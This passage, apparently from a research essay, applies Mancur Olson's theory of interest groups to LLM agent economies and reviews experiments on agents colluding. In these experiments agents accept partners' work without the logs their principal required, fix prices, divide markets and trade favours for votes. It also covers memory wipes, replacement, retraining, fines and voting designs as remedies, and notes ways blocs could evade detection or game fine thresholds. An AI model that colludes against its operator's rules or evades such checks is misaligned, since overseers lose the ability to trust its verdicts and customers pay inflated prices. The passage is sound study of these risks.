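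Leaders can keep their position without allies. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents contributed to a common fund and elected a manager who could reward and punish them. In groups built on one model, the first elected manager was never replaced in 27 elections. In groups that mixed models, only 4 of 48 elections brought a new manager.

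Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to a divided opposition. The candidate with the most votes wins, so a manager with two votes beats three challengers with one each. Like Olson's unorganised consumers, the challengers have difficulty organising, because they would have to agree on a single candidate. Another explanation is that most groups were already cooperating well, so the agents had little reason to want a new manager.

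Paying the manager encouraged rent-seeking. When the manager had no salary, only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered favours for votes. When the manager had a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents began to do so too, and only GPT-4o agents never did. But agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. Each setup had five trials, and the results don't include a margin of error, so the exact rates are uncertain.

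### Separating coalitions from habit

A proper test of the fifth premise needs a rule that benefits some agents, a shock that makes the rule harmful, and agents who are free both to organise and to repeal the rule. None of these studies combines all three. The shared computer could, with the morning rule as the rule and the faster machine as the shock. The three possible causes of delay would produce different results, so researchers could try to tell them apart by repeating the run with one thing altered at a time and comparing how long the timetable takes to change.

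| Alteration | Shared habit | Separate self-interest | Organised coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the morning hours to four other agents | Votes stay the same | The new holders oppose change | The new holders oppose change once they have organised |
| Close private channels and ban side payments | No effect | No effect | Opposition weakens |
| Remind every agent that the timetable can change | Opposition may disappear | Little effect | Little effect |
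| Offer the holders more than they would lose | No more effect than a reminder | Holders accept | Holders accept if they can agree how to share the payment |

Researchers should first use Rehm's data to calculate what each agent gains or loses from the old timetable, then compare how the gainers and losers voted. If the two groups voted much the same way, that would suggest the agents were acting out of habit. A large difference would suggest they were voting for their own interests, but it wouldn't show whether they had organised.

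Moving the morning hours to other agents is a stronger test, because the models, instructions and wording all stay the same. If the original four keep opposing the new timetable after losing their privilege, they weren't defending a rent.

Closing the private channels then shows whether four agents are acting as a coalition or each voting for themselves. Suppose the timetable normally takes 40 rounds to change, 35 without private channels, and 10 with a reminder. Organising would account for about five rounds of the delay, and inattention for up to 30. The five rounds would be a minimum, because agents might still coordinate through public messages.

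Researchers should also count what agents spend on keeping the rule, including credits, computing and favours. A coalition has to reward its supporters or punish those who leave, which a convention doesn't require. A few agents may also vote against their own interest because an agent that benefits from the rule has promised them something, and such votes are among the clearest signs of organisation.

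These counts have to come from recorded actions, because agents talk about deals far more often than they complete them. Zhang and Shang searched messages for promises and found 169 candidates, but the search could not distinguish requests and hypothetical offers from real commitments. They therefore counted an exchange of a vote for work only if the request, the vote, the election win and the promised task appeared in the records in that order.

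## Does replacing agents or erasing their memory break up coalitions?

Olson expected an upheaval to clear away old coalitions, but he expected constant instability to create rent-seeking too. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares a "roving bandit", who takes everything and moves on, with a secure ruler, who gains by leaving people a reason to produce.

Rose-Ackerman (2003), in *Was Mancur a Maoist?*, finds that Olson was inconsistent, because he first praised instability for upsetting entrenched interests and later preferred one lasting ruler to competing bandits. The two views are easier to reconcile if the upheaval happens once and stability follows. An operator of AI agents could replace them once and then leave the new ones in place, or could keep replacing them indefinitely.

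An operator can replace some agents while the rest keep their memories, replace all of them at once, or bring in newcomers that run on a different model. Wiping an agent's memory has the same effect as replacing it with a fresh copy.

### Two agents that stop checking each other's work

The best evidence comes from a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed for *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). Two agents work together over several episodes. In each episode, both complete a task, such as finding out whether a piece of code has a bug, and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of its partner's work. But a log runs to thousands of characters, far more than the agents can send each other, so they can follow this rule only by rejecting.

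The reward encourages them to break it. Each agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model whose work was correct 87% of the time. At that rate, an agent averages 17.4 points per episode if both accept without checking, and 2.6 if both reject. Luo and colleagues report that in the original study of ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

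This is collusion because the two agents break a rule their principal set. It is an imperfect model of a distributional coalition, since they take nothing from other agents and exclude nobody. But both gain from the arrangement, and researchers can see exactly when it ends.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Adrian Cahyono tested what ends collusion between two agents. Cahyono saved each pair's history after both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed it many times with one thing changed. The 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, produced 1,325 runs. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

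| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop the reward and tell the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Stop the reward and replace one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace one agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Replace both agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Stop the reward and wipe both memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |
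| Stop the reward and delete only past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Stop the reward and delete only the reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Stop the reward and delete only private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

### What kept the collusion going

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, but most pairs that had started colluding continued after a notice told them that rewards had stopped. Fining agents 10 points for each acceptance without a log made little difference. When a message also named the violation, collusion fell to 19% with GPT-6-Luna but stayed above 80% with the other two models.

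The collusion depended on the agents' memories. Wiping both agents' memories ended it in every history, but deleting one part of them ended it in only one of nine cases. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding without its past chat, while DeepSeek continued whichever part it lost. An operator who deletes only the suspicious messages may therefore leave enough behind for the collusion to continue.

In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and let agents remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and none of the next five, when they could no longer remember the rewarded episodes. Agents with full memories still colluded 72% of the time. The memory of past rewards seems to have sustained the collusion, and colluding without a reward did not establish a tradition that outlasted that memory. Such collusion is less durable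 than Olson's organisations, whose officers still draw salaries after the original purpose has gone.

Removing the original cause of the collusion worked immediately. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents whose memories had been wiped. Nobody had to detect the collusion first. But the agents lost nothing from this change, since they could now follow the rule and still earn the reward. The four agents that hold the morning hours on the shared computer would lose 40 credits a day if someone repealed their rule, so they would have a reason to resist.

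These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The type of task also matters. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that rewards had stopped nearly ended the collusion, which continued in 1 of 25 episodes.

### The colluder that stays behind

When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference.

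Collusion continued if the reward continued. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one new agent, compared with 4 of 15 with two. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached this point, even when both agents were new. The newcomers seem to have learned mainly from the reward, since having a colluding partner clearly raised their acceptance rate only with Gemini. Collusion returned sooner with one new agent mostly because the other was already willing.

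The remaining agents showed no sign of loyalty. In another test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived. If the agent honestly said no, the partner would lose 10 points. Colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, yet none lied to protect a partner. Cahyono concludes that a colluder has come to believe a summary is enough evidence, and this belief doesn't depend on any particular partner, which makes the behaviour more like a habit than an alliance. A coalition held together by favours might break up more easily, because a newcomer wouldn't know what its predecessor owed.

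### Changing the model

When a colluder was replaced with a different model and the reward continued, collusion usually returned. Across the six possible pairings of different models, it returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new, the same pairings colluded within five episodes in 38 of 90 runs.

Choosing a more capable model does not help either. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for testing, collusion in the original study ranged from 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B to 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best on the tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes. Greater competence can make the problem worse, because the more often an agent's partner is right, the more the agent gains by accepting without checking.

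Retraining worked much better. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the same game but scored its verdicts by the evidence behind them. The model lost a point for accepting without the log, scored zero for rejecting without it, and earned a point for a correct verdict based on the log. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, while the share of tasks the agents got right barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

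When a retrained agent was paired with an ordinary one, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary agent in the same position. Its partner's rate barely changed, at 69%. Retraining some of the agents can therefore break up collusion that needs everyone's agreement, but it doesn't reform the other agents. The developer also has to know which kind of collusion to train against.

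Neither study tested a new model with a colluding agent's notes, although an operator might well upgrade an agent this way. Part of a memory was often enough to sustain collusion, so the collusion could easily continue after such an upgrade.

### Why older pricing agents needed the same partner

Earlier pricing agents stopped colluding much more readily when their partners changed. Many used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price after each combination of recent prices, and updates the table as it plays. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pairs of these agents could learn to keep prices high.

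In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents, then stopped the learning and matched agents from different pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had let their rematched agents keep learning, and those agents' extra profits fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20% before partly recovering.

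Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) explain in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that each agent's table is fitted to the rival it trained with. Two pairs may settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut. If an agent from one pair then meets an agent from the other, neither gets the response it learned to expect. Further learning can restore high prices, but it takes so many rounds that the researchers doubt it would be feasible in a real market. Collusion did carry over to new rivals when agents could see only their own last price, because this forced them to learn simpler strategies.

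A language model can state what it has learned as a sentence, such as "a summary is good enough", and apply it to any partner. This may explain why replacing a partner is less effective at breaking up coalitions of language models, but the comparison is between two different games. In Cahyono's small pilot of a pricing game, three pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled on high prices. Both prices stayed in the collusive range for all 30 of the periods that followed, but for only 9 of 30 when a new seller replaced one of the pair. Even then competition didn't return, because new sellers tended to start above the monopoly price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also found that a language model could not sustain collusion with a Q-learning agent, which ignored its attempts to cooperate.

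### How many members have to go

Suppose a group has k members, and an operator replaces each with probability p, independently of the others. If one survivor can rebuild the group, the group disappears only when the operator replaces every member, which happens with probability

p × p × … × p = p^k.

If each member independently has a 50% chance of being replaced, all members of a pair are replaced 25% of the time, and all members of a group of five only about 3% of the time. Even if the operator targets offenders and has a 90% chance of catching and replacing each one, a group of five still has a 41% chance of keeping at least one member.

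The probability that the group disappears depends on how many survivors it needs to rebuild. If a group of five needs two, it disappears when one or none is left. With p = 0.5, the probability of that is (1 + 5)/32, or about 19%.

If the operator repeats the replacement every month and one survivor is enough, a pair lasts four months on average and a group of five lasts 32. In the earlier model, where the number of groups settles at b/d, d would be 1/4 for pairs and 1/32 for groups of five. Random turnover would therefore remove small groups much faster than large ones, even though Olson expected small groups to organise more easily.

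The timing of replacements can matter more than their number. If an operator replaces all five members of a coalition on the same day, nobody is left to rebuild it. If the operator replaces one each month, four experienced members remain to recruit each newcomer, and after five months the coalition may still exist with none of its original members. Olson gives the similar example of a veterans' association that admits veterans of later wars.

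Replacing agents one at a time works better if each replacement comes before the remaining agents can recruit the last newcomer. In Cahyono's experiment, no pair colluded in the first episode after one agent was replaced, but most colluded again within five episodes. Replacing the second agent after one episode would have left the newcomer little time to learn from it.

Members may also disappear together. If all five run on one model and there is a 50% chance that its developer retires it, the group has a 50% chance of disappearing instead of 3%, assuming the replacements don't inherit any notes.

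Coalitions can form again even after every agent is replaced, if the incentives to form them remain. When Cahyono replaced both agents but kept the reward, the new DeepSeek agents colluded in 79% of episodes, as often as when only one agent was replaced. Interest groups also returned in post-war Germany, because the same industries and workers still had reasons to organise.

### What turnover costs

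Replacing agents or erasing their memory destroys useful knowledge along with harmful agreements. Luo and colleagues object to restricting agents' histories because memory makes them useful for long work. In the first task of the shared-computer experiment, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid an average of 101 credits for machine time, while those with more time bid 46. By the third task, agents close to their deadlines bid only 70, and the others bid 225. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents had learned to recognise when they no longer had time to finish and so left the machine to others. Agents without memory couldn't have learned this, though the lesson may not have lasted, since the two groups bid similar amounts in the fourth task.

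Trust also depends on memory. In the same experiment, agents that couldn't remember earlier rounds stopped both forming coalitions and returning favours. An operator that wipes every agent's memory each week may prevent a bloc from forming, but it also prevents two agents from swapping hours when one needs the machine now and the other needs it tomorrow.

Turnover also gives agents less reason to care about the future. In the earlier example of three sellers, keeping the price high paid better than undercutting if d, the value today of a credit earned next round, was above two thirds. Now suppose an operator replaces each seller with probability q every round, and a seller cares only about what it earns itself. The condition becomes

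d(1 − q) > 2/3.

With d = 0.9, the cartel breaks down once q is above about 26%.

The same calculation applies to honest work. Suppose an agent can earn 30 credits a round by doing good work, or 90 once by taking its customers' payments and delivering nothing, after which they all leave. Cheating then becomes more profitable than honest work at the same turnover rate, 26%. Turnover fast enough to break up the cartel would therefore also give this agent a reason to cheat its customers, like one of Olson's roving bandits.

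Agents that act for a lasting owner may avoid this problem. An agent that values its company's future profits won't cheat customers just because another agent will replace it, but it won't leave a cartel for that reason either. Replacement makes agents short-sighted only if they care just about what happens during their own tenure.

### From two agents to a population

A pair is unusually favourable to a surviving colluder, because half of the original group remains and the newcomer has nobody else to learn from. In a population of 100, a lone survivor would meet many agents that follow the rule. In Cahyono's experiment, even one such partner had some influence on the survivor after the reward stopped. GPT-6-Luna's remaining agents accepted 73% of the time beside a newcomer, down from 88% beside their old partners, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 56%. The formula p^k may therefore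 overestimate how well large groups survive.

But the naming-game experiments found that a committed minority could sometimes convert a whole population. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes research showing that how large the minority must be depends on how agents meet. A surviving coalition member might convert a few agents it meets repeatedly more easily than a population that mixes at random.

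Large populations also leave shared records. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a forbidden strategy can persist after the decision that introduced it if it remains in messages, text or shared files. Agents that are unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut may follow one presented as somebody else's established plan. Cahyono's newcomers didn't copy their partners in this way without a reward, but they saw only short messages and could see the rule.

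Public records can preserve prices too. In a pilot auction with five buyers and five sellers, Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories. The sellers then read the trade record and kept asking the last price. Wiping private memories therefore doesn't necessarily reset a population's behavior. The result isn't evidence of collusion, though, because the sellers had nothing to gain from undercutting each other.

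The few studies of larger groups mostly concern cooperation. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents contribute to common funds in groups of four, and asked them privately what others usually gave and what they ought to give. After adversarial agents disrupted the groups, the shared expectations recovered faster than behaviour did. A norm may therefore survive a change in membership even when the agents no longer appear to follow it.

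The choice of model also affects cooperation in larger groups. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of 12 agents decided how much to give one another. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those running GPT-4o. Whether turnover preserves a coalition or breaks it up could therefore depend on the model. Kumar and colleagues list newcomers joining an established group, larger populations and mixtures of models among the conditions still to be tested.

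The experiments with pairs also leave out the agents' owners. Suppose the operator of the shared computer replaces all four agents in the morning bloc, but counts each company's ten finished tasks towards its new agent's record. The new agents can still book the morning hours and resell them at a profit, so they have the same reason to defend the rule as their predecessors did, even if they remember nothing and nobody recruits them.

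## How population size, ownership and rules could limit coalitions

Replacing the agents in the morning bloc fails as long as their successors still profit from the rule. An operator could instead try to shrink that profit or make the bloc harder to hold together by adding more agents, changing who owns them, fining those that collude, dividing up the power to make rules, or auctioning privileges.

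### Adding sellers to a market

A price cartel becomes harder to hold together as it grows, because each member's share of the profit shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same. In the earlier example, three sellers shared a profit of 90 credits a round, and a seller that undercut the others took almost all of it once. If n sellers share the 90 credits, keeping the price high pays each of them only if

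(90/n)/(1 − d) > 90, or d > 1 − 1/n,

where d is again the value today of a credit earned next round. Two sellers need d to be above 0.5, five need it above 0.8, and twelve need it above about 0.92.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues tested markets of two to five sellers, all copies of one DeepSeek model. The copies could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions set d at 0.95. Each market size had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

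| Sellers | Average price | Rounds until prices settled | Above the competitive price for two sellers | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 195 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 208 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 542 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | Never settled | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Under their demand formula, it is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The last column uses these lower prices. By this measure, even five sellers charged about 15% more than the competitive price. But the five sellers' prices never settled, so some of the excess may reflect confusion instead of collusion.

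Adding a third seller increased collusion. Three sellers reached the most profitable price for a cartel, which is $2.00 by the same formula, while two sellers reached only $1.80, below their cartel price of $1.92. The cartel price is higher with three sellers because customers with more products to choose from are less likely to buy nothing.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the five sellers' failure to collude to uncertainty about what rivals will do. Impatience doesn't easily explain it, because the sellers' discount factor of 0.95 is well above the 0.8 they would need, though that threshold assumes identical products and so is only a rough guide here. In their written reasoning, the copies recommended staying at $2.00 in line with the others when there were three sellers, but wrote mostly about the danger of being undercut when there were five.

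Copies that can talk to each other are much less uncertain about what the others will do. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, which used three to eight sellers, sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A limit of four or five sellers therefore probably applies only to agents that have to guess each other's intentions.

Adding agents does even less to stop a coalition that wants a favourable rule. A cartel needs almost every seller to join, but the morning bloc needs only enough votes. Four agents out of 12 will accept 3 credits of damage for every credit they gain, whereas four out of 120 will accept 30. Each outsider also loses less in the larger population, so it has less reason to resist. A larger population may therefore have fewer cartels but lobbies that do more damage. Ownership also matters, because ten new sellers owned by one company add only one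 competitor.

### Giving owners a stake in the whole economy

Under Olson's condition, a coalition with a share s of the economy will accept up to 1/s credits of damage to the economy for every credit it takes from others. A company that owned all twelve agents would have an s of 1, so a rule that slowed the machine would cost it money and bring it no gain. But single ownership helps only if the company tells its agents to pursue the company's overall interest and doesn't judge each agent by its own results.

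Separate companies could get part of the same benefit by sharing profits. Suppose each of the twelve pays a fraction k of its agent's earnings into a pool, which they divide equally. If the morning bloc takes T credits from the other eight, it pays kT of that into the pool, and the other eight pay in kT less. The pool stays the same size, so the bloc keeps (1 − k)T. But it still bears its full share of any damage, so it will accept damage L only if

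L < (1 − k)T/s.

With T = 40 and s = 1/3, the bloc would accept a rule that destroyed up to 120 credits if the companies shared none of their earnings, and up to 60 if they shared half. If they shared two thirds, it would drop any rule that destroyed more than the 40 credits it gained.

Sharing earnings weakens the incentive to work. A company that shares half its earnings keeps about 54% of any extra credit its agent earns, including what it gets back from the pool. If it shares two thirds, it keeps about 39%, which might not be enough to pay for a better agent.

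A more serious objection is that common ownership concentrates power. An owner of all twelve agents has an encompassing interest on the machine, because it bears all the damage done there, but a narrow interest in the wider economy, because it doesn't bear the damage to people who buy the finished software. If these agents were the only suppliers, their owner could charge a monopoly price without forming a coalition. A fund with a small stake in every company would be less dangerous, but somebody would have to decide how it voted, and others would have a reason to try to control that decision.

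None of the agent experiments discussed so far compares patterns of ownership, so the case for this remedy depends on Olson's arithmetic. His warning about Sweden also applies, because a department that controls a scarce resource can pursue its own interest inside a larger organisation.

### A market with fines

The best test of enforced rules is in *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The market had two firms and two products, and each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival.

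The settings of the original market-division experiment show why the firms might collude. If the firms together make Q units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. Each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50.

| | Each firm does its best against the other | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Output of cheaper product | 47 units | 60 units |
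| Output of dearer product | 27 units | None |
| Price | $63 | $70 |
| Profit per firm per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market is worth about $356 a round to each firm, and customers pay almost $7 more per unit. The firms don't need to talk, because each can see from past output that the other has stopped making its product.

The researchers tested three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both against themselves and against each other. The agents kept notes between rounds but couldn't exchange messages. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs:

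- **No rules.** The agents' instructions told them to maximise long-run profit.
- **A written ban.** The instructions also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms.
- **Enforced rules.** A program checked the public record for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A firm first got a warning. If the signs continued, it lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, with a minimum fine of $200. The program could also suspend a firm for several rounds. Two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that reduced later fines.

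The researchers then scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with what independent firms would do. In the example above, complete division of the market would count as severe.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
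| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings of models, but the agents still broke the rules. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The fines account for part of the fall in profit.

### Why the written ban did less

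Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterrence. If p is the chance that a firm is punished and S is what the punishment costs it, collusion stops being profitable when pS is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Under the written ban, S was zero, so this condition could not be met. In the example, a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which deters a gain of $356 only if the firm has at least a 57% chance of being fined. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20% chance is enough.

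The wording of the ban may have weakened it further. Each firm was told not to specialise, but also to choose whatever quantities maximised its own profit. A firm with one cheap product could easily read the second instruction as permission to ignore the first. Under the ban, GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while Grok-4 Fast's fell from 3.20 to 2.40.

Written bans can work, though. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above the $1 production cost and lower than the competitive price, so the instruction overcorrected. A seller can obey such a ban by cutting its price, but it is much less obvious how a producer that can make only one product cheaply should obey a ban on specialising.

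Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the agents' instructions greatly affected how far prices rose. Results this sensitive to wording are a poor basis for a rule. In an economy with many owners, each owner also writes its own agent's instructions. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little reason to include a ban on collusion, and that regulators may be unable to check whether they did.

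The comparison between the two kinds of rule isn't entirely fair, because the enforced rules came with more information. Every round, each firm got a notice of whether it was under review, along with advice to make a wider range of products. A run with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from punishment.

A second problem is that the program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. A firm could therefore improve its score by making a few extra units of its more expensive product while keeping total output low. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds like these.

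Fines can also punish useful behaviour. Each firm in the example makes one product for $10 less than its rival, so specialising would be cheapest, provided something else kept prices down. A rule that treats specialisation as collusion makes production more expensive. The researchers have not tested the rules with more than two firms, with private messages, or with new firms entering, so it is also unclear how well they would work under those conditions.

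### Who writes the rules?

In that experiment, the researchers wrote the rules and the firms couldn't change them. If agents can vote on the fines, a coalition has a reason to capture the vote.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a separation of powers to prevent this. Agents write and vote on rules for particular tasks, ordinary software carries the rules out, and human judges handle violations. Every agent must be traceable to a human owner, who pays a deposit and can lose it if the agent breaks the rules. Agents can't change the voting procedure, the basic constitution or how the system calculates their reputations.

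A new rule needs at least five sponsors, and 60% of agents have to vote. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the one that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. The software also looks for voting blocs by measuring how similar the agents' rankings are. It can delay a proposal if a suspected bloc has enough votes to affect the result.

When agents rank only a few proposals, similar rankings are weak evidence of a bloc. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 ways, so if 200 agents ranked them at random, about 166 of the 19,900 pairs of agents would submit identical rankings. Copies of one model would agree far more often, even if they had never communicated. A real bloc could also hide by agreeing on its first choice and shuffling the rest. Ruan and Zhang accept that small or occasional blocs may escape detection.

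AgentCity has no results that show whether this would work. Ruan and Zhang report only that pilot studies with five agents showed the design was feasible. The main experiment, still in progress when they published, would run 200 agents for 200 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers would remove 20 agents with high reputations and add ten free riders and a bloc of five agents with identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of coordination to detect. They planned to measure how quickly the system detects the bloc, how many projects the agents finish, and whether agents comply more with enforced rules than with rules that are only written down.

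The design creates new positions that a coalition could capture. Four official agents register members, run debates, present the evidence and turn approved proposals into code. They can't vote, but they influence what the voters see, and Ruan and Zhang assume that they are honest. The design also assumes that most owners act in good faith, since a dishonest majority could take over the vote. Ruan and Zhang estimate that the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 under its default settings, so humans would have to adjust the fees or payments.

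Rehm's fishery experiment suggests that influence over the ballot can be as valuable as votes. A law to remove an agent passed much more easily if the removal was delayed and the preview named nobody. The voters mostly understood what such a law would do. When they could read its full code, 80% of their written explanations mentioned the removal, yet 35% of the votes were still in favour. A rule can therefore attract support by describing its victims in general terms, as the morning rule does by excluding agents with fewer than ten finished tasks.

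Adding one sentence to the ballot could also change the outcome. In the harshest setting, agents accepted their own removal in 34% of votes. This rose to 91% when the added sentence appealed to their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when it told them to act in their own interest. Whoever writes that sentence could therefore have more power over the result than any voter.

Giving one agent the power to make laws removes the need for a vote but doesn't solve the problem of capture. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, the share of groups that got through the harshest setting without starvation rose from 2.5% to 15%. The difference could have been due to chance, and giving the agents more time to reason raised the share to 27.5% without a single ruler. The ruler also passed slightly fewer laws than the majority had. Inequality didn't clearly increase, but a ruler has little opportunity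 to build up privileges in a dozen rounds of fishing.

Together, these two projects suggest preventing agents from changing some rules, especially those on voting, fines and what a ballot has to disclose. Agents then can't capture these rules by voting. But their owners can still lobby the humans who control the rules, and those humans may be slow to change a rule that has stopped working.

### Bidding for the right to act

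Auctions leave fewer decisions for a coalition to influence, because the highest bidder wins without a vote. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions to organise agents that solve problems together. At each step, every agent that considers itself suited to the situation bids to act. The winner acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that completes the task collects the reward.

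Suppose a planning agent bids 2 credits for the first step and pays them to the system. A solving agent then bids 5 credits for the second step and pays them to the planner. If the solution earns 10 credits, the planner gains 3 credits and the solver gains 5. The planner earns money only if its plan is good enough that another agent will pay to continue from it.

Every agent also pays a regular fee to stay in the population, called rent, though it isn't rent in the sense used here. The system removes agents that run out of money. It creates new ones by altering the instructions of rich agents and correcting those of failed ones. It sets each newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so the newcomer always wins the first auction it enters, but goes bankrupt if it isn't worth its bid.

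The approach worked well in some tests. On questions about company finances, the population averaged 52.5% correct, while a single agent with access to every tool averaged 45%. The population's average was 48% without auctions and 26% when the researchers stopped introducing corrected versions of failed agents, which suggests that new entrants mattered more than auctions, at least on this task. On mathematics problems, the population's best run reached 57%, but its average was 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%.

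Qi and colleagues also tested whether a more capable agent would take over. They added an agent with access to every tool to a population in which the others had one tool each. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while the most successful kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies each. Its wider access to tools therefore didn't give it a monopoly. But the populations were small, with 10 to 17 agents according to John's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (2026), and the agents couldn't make deals with one another.

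Bankruptcy would not remove a successful coalition. If the planner and the solver were partners, the solver could outbid a more capable agent by offering 50 credits for a step worth only 10. The pair would lose nothing, because the money would go to the planner. Qi and colleagues show that such a group can survive, and perhaps become a monopoly, if it doesn't lose money in its dealings with outsiders. A group that collects rent from outsiders easily meets that condition.

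Auctioning the morning hours on the shared computer would move the rent from the bloc to the operator. The operator might then delay installing a faster machine to keep hours scarce.

The agents could still rig the bids, especially if there are few of them. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a market in which cheap agents bought and sold information. They achieved 82% of the accuracy gain from using a stronger model, at about a tenth of that model's cost. But only two agents competed to supply each kind of source, and sellers in the pricing experiment colluded most quickly when there were two of them.

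### Open entry

A coalition that keeps its price high or its service poor gives outsiders a reason to compete with it. The operator of the shared computer could reserve one of the four morning hours for agents with fewer than ten finished tasks, so that the bloc could not shut newcomers out completely.

Economy of Minds guarantees newcomers a first turn, which is the closest thing to a test of open entry. But the researchers created the newcomers and decided when they entered, and the established agents couldn't vote to exclude them or persuade customers to avoid them. The test therefore doesn't show whether open entry would survive a coalition that wanted to end it.

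A company could exploit help for newcomers by repeatedly registering fake new agents to claim the reserved hour. AgentCity's deposits would make this expensive, but they would also benefit an established bloc by keeping out small companies that can't afford them.

### Expiry dates for rules

An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless agents vote to renew it. Suppose changing a rule on the shared computer takes nine of the twelve votes. The four agents in the morning bloc can then block any repeal. If the rule has an expiry date, the bloc needs nine votes to renew it, so it has to win over five of the other eight agents.

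Expiry dates also limit how many old rules build up. In the earlier example, a society that passed four rules a year and repealed none had 400 after a century. If every rule lapsed after ten years and none were renewed, the number would settle at 40. If half were renewed each time, it would settle at 80, and if 90% were renewed, it would eventually reach 400. Expiry dates therefore help only if renewal is difficult enough that a substantial share of rules lapse.

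Each time a rule comes up for renewal, groups can also spend as much fighting over it as they did originally. Useful rules may lapse too, because nobody votes to renew them. In *Emergence World*, the GPT-5-mini agents never voted on anything, so expiry dates would soon have left them with no laws.

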